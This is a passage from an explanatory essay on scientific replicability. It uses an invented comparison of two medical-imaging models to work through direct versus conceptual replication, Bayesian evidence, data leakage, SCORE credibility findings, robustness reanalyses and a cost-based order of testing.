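Christian Crandall and Jeffrey Sherman argue the opposite in *On the Scientific Superiority of Conceptual Replications for Scientific Progress* (2016), because a direct replication repeats any flaw in the original procedure. According to Sikorski and Andreoletti's *Epistemic Functions of Replicability in Experimental Sciences* (2023), the philosopher Uljana Feest similarly argues that direct replication can expose random errors but not systematic ones. Feest doesn't think conceptual replication solves the problem either, since it requires a better grasp of the concepts than psychologists usually have. Zech and colleagues' X-ray study supports the point about direct replication. Their model's AUC held up on new patients from the same two hospitals, even though it came largely from telling the hospitals apart.

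Some recent work tries to replace the distinction between direct and conceptual replication. Brian Nosek and Tim Errington, in *What Is Replication?* (2020), define a replication as a study for which any outcome would count as evidence about the earlier claim. By this definition, if the researchers would treat a failure in the warm room as irrelevant to the claim about the warm cup, the study is not a replication, even if it succeeds. Edouard Machery, in *What Is a Replication?* (2020), holds that the distinction is confused, and that a replication draws a new sample of those parts of a study that the researchers regard as interchangeable, such as the participants or the test questions. For Machery, a test at a second hospital is a replication if the first team regards its hospital as one of many, but a new study if the team regards the hospital as fixed.

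Both proposals rightly base the decision on the scope of the original claim, but researchers can still disagree about what the claim covered, and therefore about failures. Sikorski and Andreoletti keep the older distinction between direct and conceptual replication and defend both. In their view, a failed direct replication is informative because the two studies are very similar, while a failed conceptual replication gives little insight because it has many possible causes. They consider a successful conceptual replication valuable because it supports the hypothesis without relying on the first study's assumptions.

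### The dispute in numbers

Bayes' rule shows how much each result should change someone's mind. Suppose a doctor gives the claim that B is better than A a probability of 0.5 before the repeat. If the claim is false, a repeat will wrongly succeed 5% of the time. If it is true, a repeat with an unchanged procedure succeeds 90% of the time, and one with a changed procedure only 60%, because the change may introduce problems of its own. After a success, the probability of the claim is

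(0.5 × chance of success if true) / (0.5 × chance of success if true + 0.5 × 0.05)

and the calculation for a failure is the same with the chances of failure.

| Procedure | Probability after a success | Probability after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Changed | 0.92 | 0.30 |

The two procedures differ most when the replication fails, as Sikorski and Andreoletti would expect. A failure with the unchanged procedure nearly refutes the claim. A failure with the changed procedure is weaker evidence against the claim, though not negligible, and leaves its probability at 0.30. Successes with the two procedures look almost equally good as evidence for the claim.

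That near-equality is misleading because the two rows are about different claims. The unchanged procedure tests whether B beats A under the original conditions, and the changed one tests whether B beats A more widely. Suppose the doctor cares about the wider claim, and B may owe its lead to the first hospital's scanner. Then, if the wider claim is false, the unchanged procedure might still succeed, say, 50% of the time instead of 5%. A success would raise the probability of the wider claim from 0.5 to only 0.64, while a success with a changed procedure that removes the scanner's influence would still raise it to 0.92.

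Pashler and Harris's objection can also be quantified. Suppose researchers try five changed procedures and publish if at least one works. If the claim is false, they will still publish 23% of the time, compared with 5% if they try only one. A reader who knows there were five attempts, but only that at least one worked, would give the claim a probability of 0.81, compared with 0.92 after a single attempt that worked. With 20 attempts, the probability would be 0.61, hardly higher than before the research.

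The same calculation applies to the defence that Simons worried about. Suppose B fails at the second hospital, and its developers say that the scanners there were so unsuitable that B would have won only 10% of the time even if the wider claim were true. If they are right, the failure lowers the probability of the claim only from 0.5 to 0.49. But a success there would then have raised it only to 0.67, not to the 0.92 that the developers would no doubt have claimed. They can't discount a failure and also claim strong support from a success, and the way to hold them to one estimate is to ask for it before the second hospital runs the test.

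## Does passing one test predict passing another?

Passing one test is at best weak evidence about the others, and every combination of passes and failures can occur. For example, a perfect rerun is almost no evidence of how B will do at a second hospital, and B can win there even if the first team's program no longer runs. The table gives a case for each combination, mostly from the invented comparison. Technical failures include code that nobody can find or run.

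| Technical | Statistical | Conceptual | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass | pass | pass | B detects a sign of the disease that shows up on any scanner |
| pass | pass | fail | B recognises one hospital's scanner, much as the pneumonia detector recognised hospitals |
| pass | fail | fail | B won only with the seed that the team happened to use |
| pass | fail | pass | B really is better, but the repeat on 1,000 new patients was too small to show it, and larger studies elsewhere did |
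| fail | pass | pass | The team lost its code, and other hospitals built their own versions of A and B and confirmed the lead |
| fail | pass | fail | The team lost its code, and a rebuilt B wins again at the first hospital but loses where the scanners differ |
| fail | fail | pass | The shared code crashes and a bad repair makes B lose at home, while programmers elsewhere build B correctly from the paper and it wins |
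| fail | fail | fail | B's score was 804, a typing error turned it into 840, and A was better all along |

If B is better across hospitals in general, it should usually be better at the first hospital too. So when a result fails on new patients at the first hospital but holds at others, the first suspects are a faulty repeat and bad luck. Bad luck is common, because a repeat on 1,000 patients fails to detect a true lead of 2 points about half the time.

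Drummond (2009), in *Replicability is not Reproducibility*, retells the dispute over whether light travels at a finite speed. In the 1670s the astronomer Ole Rømer noticed that the timing of the eclipses of Jupiter's moon Io depended on where the Earth was in its orbit. He concluded that light takes time to travel, but many astronomers preferred explanations based on Jupiter's orbit and its moons. In 1729 James Bradley found small shifts in the positions of stars that a finite speed of light would also explain, and this convinced most of the doubters. The strength of Bradley's method was that it had almost nothing in common with Rømer's, since observing more eclipses of Io would not have ruled out the rival explanations.

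### Data leakage

A result can pass the first two tests and then fail in use. The best-known cause is leakage, which gives a model information that it will not have when doctors use it.

Suppose 312 patients appear twice among the first hospital's 5,000 records. The team doesn't notice and splits the records at random into 4,000 for training and 1,000 for testing. On average, about 100 of the test records will have a copy in the training set. B is flexible enough to memorize its training cases, so it gets all 100 copies right. A is too simple to memorize anything and gets 82 of them right, its usual rate.

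| | Copies of training records | Other patients | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test records | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| A right | 82 | 738 | 820 |
| B right | 100 | 740 | 840 |

On the patients that neither model has seen before, B leads by 740 to 738, or 0.2 points instead of 2.

A rerun will give 820 and 840 again. New seeds don't move the duplicate records. A new split does, but about 100 test records will again have a copy in the training data. Even repeating the whole study on 5,000 new records will give B the same false lead if the hospital still enters some patients twice. Testing the two finished models on 1,000 patients who are not in the training data would expose the problem, because A would get about 820 right and B about 822. A doctor's new patients would not be in the training data either.

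Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) distinguish eight types of leakage in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*. The last column of the table, added here, shows whether testing the finished model on new cases from the same source would expose the leak.

| Type | Example | Exposed by new cases? |
|---|---|---|
| No separate test set | Scoring B on the records that trained it | yes |
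| Preprocessing before the split | Filling in missing values from all the records together | yes |
| Choosing inputs on all the data | Picking the blood tests that best predict the disease in training and test patients alike | yes |
| Duplicates | The same X-ray in both parts | yes |
| Illegitimate inputs | Using blood-pressure drugs to predict high blood pressure | no |
| Test data older than the training data | Predicting last year's cases with a model trained on this year's | yes, if the new cases are later |
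| Related cases in both parts | Tissue images from one patient in training and test sets | yes, if the patients are new |
| Unrepresentative test cases | Leaving out borderline cases of autism | no, if researchers pick the new cases in the same way |

The blood-pressure model comes from a published study and passes both the technical and the statistical test. Many patients in a hospital's records already take blood-pressure drugs, so a fresh sample from those records will show the same high accuracy. The model is useless for people who haven't been diagnosed yet, and they are the only ones who need the prediction.

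Kapoor and Narayanan also count the pneumonia detector as leakage, of the last type in the table. Their definition covers any study whose test cases do not come from the population its claim is about. By that definition, the same model can have leakage in a paper that claims it detects pneumonia anywhere, but not in one that claims it detects pneumonia at two named hospitals.

To measure the effect of leakage, Kapoor and Narayanan looked at research that predicts civil wars. They found 12 papers that used a separate test set and shared complete code and data. Four reported that complex machine learning models did better than logistic regression, which political scientists have used for decades. All four had leakage, and Kapoor and Narayanan found no errors in the other eight. One of the four filled in missing values for the training and test data together, two wrongly reused a dataset with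 missing values already filled in, and one used inputs that were proxies for the outcome. After corrections, the advantage of the complex models disappeared in three of the papers. In the fourth, it fell from 0.14 to 0.01 in AUC.

All four papers had appeared in leading journals, and no reviewer could have found the errors by reading the text. According to *(Ir)Reproducible Machine Learning*, an earlier version of the study, the errors were found only by examining the code.

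Another of the 12 papers, by Blair and Sambanis, reported a result that could be rerun but was statistically uncertain. Their model had an AUC of 0.85 and beat four other models, but the test data contained only 11 outbreaks of civil war. Kapoor and Narayanan calculated a 95% interval of 0.66 to 0.95 for the AUC, and the model's advantage was not significant over any of the other four (p-values from 0.14 to 0.34).

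In 2023 they counted 294 papers with leakage, from reviews in 17 fields. The running list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 648 papers from 30 fields when it was last updated in May 2024. Four of its 41 reviews found duplicates, in autism diagnosis, toxicology, radiology and dermatology. Where a review states how many papers it checked, the share with errors ranges from 18 of 122 in neuroimaging to 17 of 17 in satellite imaging. These shares are not an error rate for science as a whole, because a field is listed only after someone finds leakage in it.

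The total is more likely too low than too high. Most reviewers read only the papers, and the civil war errors were in the code. Kapoor and Narayanan call the total a vast underestimate in *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, published in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. Leakage can also go unnoticed for years. *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*, from the same newsletter, mentions a 2020 cancer study in *Nature* that had been cited more than 600 times before anyone found the leak.

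### Three weak correlations

The reruns by Miske's group and the repeats by Tyner's group belong to SCORE, a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA funded to assess the credibility of social and behavioural research. Because SCORE tested claims from one large sample in several ways, it offers the best evidence on whether one test predicts another. Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences*, compared three measures:

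- reproducibility, which is technical replicability
- replicability on new data, which mixes the statistical and conceptual senses
- robustness, which is whether other reasonable analyses of the original data agree with the published one

The three pairs of measures had correlations of 0.30, −0.04 and −0.23. Even at 0.30, one measure accounts for only 9% of the variation in the other.

Noise may partly explain why the correlations are weak. Suppose half of all claims are sound, and two tests each pass a sound claim 80% of the time and an unsound one 20% of the time. The correlation between their outcomes would be only 0.36, even though both tests measure the same thing. A correlation of 0.30 is therefore compatible with a real common cause. Noise of this kind can weaken a positive correlation but can't make it negative, so it can't explain the correlation of −0.23.

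Abatayo and colleagues warn that the correlation between robustness and reproducibility is probably wrong because claims were selected for the robustness study partly based on whether they had already passed a rerun. If most claims that fail a rerun drop out, there is little variation in reproducibility left to correlate with robustness, and the few remaining failures may not be typical.

No discipline did best on every measure. Education and economics came out almost in reverse order:

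| | Replicability (95% interval) | Reproducibility (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Education | 0.63 (0.32 to 0.86) | 0.25 (0.06 to 0.38) |
| Economics | 0.43 (0.28 to 0.64) | 0.70 (0.56 to 0.85) |

Education had the highest replicability of any discipline and economics the lowest, but the two intervals overlap so much that the order could be due to chance. The gap in reproducibility is far too wide to be due to chance. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) links this gap to data sharing, which is more common in economics. Sharing data lets others rerun an analysis, but it doesn't make the finding true.

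Human judgement may be a better guide to whether a claim will replicate than the results of another test. In SCORE, two methods of collecting people's forecasts were 76% and 78% accurate, while three automated methods that predated large language models were unreliable. In a later competition, which Brian Nosek describes in Hannah Brown's interview *A More Mature Approach to Credibility Is Needed* (2026), language models did terribly in the first round and came close to the human forecasters in the second.

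Counting passes and failures across laboratories also doesn't show whether one success predicts another. Suppose a result replicates half the time. Every laboratory might have an even chance of success on each attempt, or the result might always work in half of the settings and never in the others. A laboratory's first success predicts its next attempt perfectly in the second case and not at all in the first. Buzbas and Devezer (2026), in *The Difference Between "Replicable" and "Not Replicable" Is Not Itself Scientifically Replicable*, prove that nobody can distinguish these cases if each laboratory contributes a single verdict, however many laboratories take part. To tell them apart, someone has to repeat the test within the same setting.

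They also make a stronger claim, that researchers cannot reliably tell a result that replicates 80% of the time from one that replicates 20% of the time. Let μ be the average rate over all the versions of an experiment that a theory allows, and ρ a number between 0 and 1 for how much the rate varies between versions. If all m repeats use the same version, the variance of the estimated rate is

μ(1 − μ) × [1/m + ((m − 1)/m) × ρ]

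With μ at 0.8, ρ at 0.3 and 100 repeats, the standard deviation is about 22 percentage points, and further repeats barely reduce it. It is the same with μ at 0.2, so the two rates are hard to tell apart. But Buzbas and Devezer accept that real replication projects do not work this way, because each laboratory makes its own choices. The variance is then μ(1 − μ)/m, so 100 laboratories would estimate each rate with a standard error of 4 points and could easily tell 80% from 20%. The stronger claim therefore applies to repeats that all copy one version of a procedure, as when a single group runs the same test repeatedly.

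### A different analysis of the same data

SCORE's measure of robustness fits none of the three senses. A robustness check uses the same data as the original study, but its analysis matches the original only in its general description.

Suppose 50 of the 1,000 test patients had an uncertain diagnosis, and the team kept them in. Another analyst might reasonably leave them out, since nobody knows whether a model was right about them. If B alone matched the recorded diagnosis for 16 of these patients and A alone for 4, leaving them out reduces B's lead to 8 of the remaining 950 patients, or 0.8 points, which is no longer significant. A rerun would not reveal this, and neither would a repeat at the same hospital or a second one if the researchers there also kept the uncertain cases.

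Aczel and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, measured how much the choice of analysis affects results. They took 100 studies published between 2009 and 2018 and picked one claim from each. At least five analysts per study independently reanalysed the original data, and other researchers judged whether the analysts' methods were appropriate. They compared the results in units of Cohen's d, a standardized difference between two averages.

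Of the reanalyses, 34% came within 0.05 of the published effect and 57% came within 0.20. The wider tolerance is generous because, for a published effect of 0.20, which psychologists usually call small, it includes everything from no effect to double the effect. The reanalyses agreed more often with the original conclusion than with the size of the effect. 74% supported the conclusion, 24% found no effect or an inconclusive one, and 2% found the opposite.

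These percentages count analyses, so a reader who sees one analysis in a paper should expect about one in four competent analysts to disagree with its conclusion. It doesn't follow that 26 of the 100 studies made wrong claims.

Analysts can disagree even when they choose the same kind of model. Buzbas, Devezer and Baumgaertner (2023), in *The logical structure of experiments*, cite a project in which many teams analysed one dataset. Two teams used logistic regression with the same number of control variables, but their confidence intervals did not overlap.

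### Does the rerun have to come first?

Wu and colleagues think it does, at least for AI in healthcare. They argue that even the research that casts doubt on conceptual replicability depended on access to code and data. Some of that research examines how a treatment's effect differs between groups of patients. Because that difference is the finding, it would make little sense to demand the same effect in every population.

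The civil war study is a strong argument for publishing code but a much weaker one for treating a matching rerun as the first hurdle. Kapoor and Narayanan needed the code to find the leaks, but they found them by reading it. If they had only run it and compared the output with the papers, they would have missed every leak. This is why they reject "same code, same data" as a definition of reproducibility on their Princeton page and count a bug that changes a paper's findings as a failure.

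Drummond takes the opposite view and considers an exact rerun the weakest way to reproduce a result. Drummond argues that a second experiment adds more the more it differs from the first, so researchers should try to replicate the result and not the experiment. Preparing every script for others to run would take authors and reviewers a lot of work. The main benefit would be catching fraud, which Drummond does not think is common enough in machine learning to justify the effort.

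Drummond's argument about evidence is sound when a different experiment succeeds, as Bradley's stars show. It is less convincing when the experiment fails, since it can fail for many reasons unrelated to the original claim. The argument about effort made sense in 2009 but is much weaker now that an AI agent can rerun a well-packaged paper for a few dollars. Reruns also catch honest mistakes, such as a typing error that turns 804 into 840, and these are probably far more common than fraud.

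Buzbas and colleagues represent an experiment mathematically by four elements: background knowledge, an assumed model of how the data arise, methods, and data. They define a result's reproducibility rate as the share of repeats that would give the same result if the experiment were repeated endlessly with new data each time. This rate depends on all four elements as well as on the truth.

So true results can fail to reproduce, as B's lead often does when a repeat is too small. False results can also reproduce perfectly, as when a program ignores the data and always reports a lead of 2 points. More realistically, Baumgaertner and colleagues (2018) note in *Openness and Reproducibility* that two laboratories with the same code can confirm each other because they share the same error.

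A new team can test a finding without the original data, but it needs a clear account of the result and how the researchers got it. Without that account the team has to guess, and its guesses can affect whether the result reproduces. Buzbas and colleagues simulated eight versions of an experiment to estimate how many ravens in a population are black, varying the statistical model, the method of estimation and the sample size. The original result was true by construction. In one version it almost never reproduced, but a replicator who didn't know the details and picked among the eight at random would have put its reproduction rate at about 60%. Auditing the original calculations still requires the data.

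In *Scientific discovery in a model-centric framework*, Devezer and colleagues (2018) simulated communities of scientists who compare statistical models and adopt the better one. Across all the simulations, there was almost no correlation (−0.02) between how often a community's results reproduced and how long it held the true model. One type of community reached perfect reproducibility while rarely holding the true model, partly because its members kept comparing the same wrong models.

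These results show only what can happen, and the simulated scientists follow simple rules. They do not show that a repeat is worthless in a real field. Vu and Faridani estimate that in experimental economics, a successful repeat made a borderline result much more credible. The mathematics does show that reproducibility is not proof of truth, and that a finding need not pass a rerun before anyone tests it in another way.

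### An order of testing

Since the tests predict one another so poorly, researchers who can't afford all of them have to choose based on cost and on what they would do after a failure. Suppose a rerun costs 1 unit and fails 25% of the time, while a test on new patients costs 50 units and fails 50% of the time. If the researchers stop at the first failure, starting with the rerun costs 1 + 0.75 × 50 = 38.5 units on average, while starting with the patients costs 50 + 0.5 × 1 = 50.5. In general, if the outcomes are independent, the cheapest approach is to run the tests in order of cost divided by chance of failing, lowest first. The saving disappears if the researchers would continue after a failed rerun.

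A team about to publish should start with the tests that need no new patients. Someone outside the team should rerun the code on a different computer and check it for data leaks, starting with duplicate patients and inputs that a doctor would not have at the time of diagnosis. Kapoor and Narayanan offer a 21-question form for this, though a reader can verify the answers only if the code and data are available. The team should then train both models with about ten random seeds and try the other analyses that a critic might reasonably prefer. If B still performs better, the paper can claim that B is better at this hospital, and the team needs a second hospital only if it wants to claim more.

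A research group that plans to spend a year improving B has more to lose. It should repeat the rerun and the search for leaks itself, because finding a flaw in the first week would save the rest of the year's work. It should then test the finished models on new patients, with a sample large enough to detect a lead smaller than the published one. If the group intends to work with another hospital's data anyway, it can start with that data and, if B loses, use the original code to find out why.

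A hospital that wants to install B should first test it on its own patients. A failed rerun would not change the result of that test, so the rerun can wait until B does worse than expected. The hospital should run B silently on patients as they arrive, using only what is in the record when a doctor would want the diagnosis. A test on old records is easier, but it would miss a leak like the blood-pressure drugs, because the old records already contain the treatment.

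Some hospitals are too small for this. With 50 patients, the standard error of B's lead would be about 4.5 points, so a clinic could not detect a true lead of 2 points, or even rule out that A is several points better. It would have to rely on results from hospitals with similar patients and equipment. In Brown's interview about a 2025 US executive order on scientific standards, Nosek objects to refusing evidence until it has passed every test, because almost no research would qualify and officials would fall back on ideology or intuition. The clinic can choose B on the best evidence available, record which tests nobody has done, and compare B's diagnoses with the confirmed ones as its own cases accumulate.
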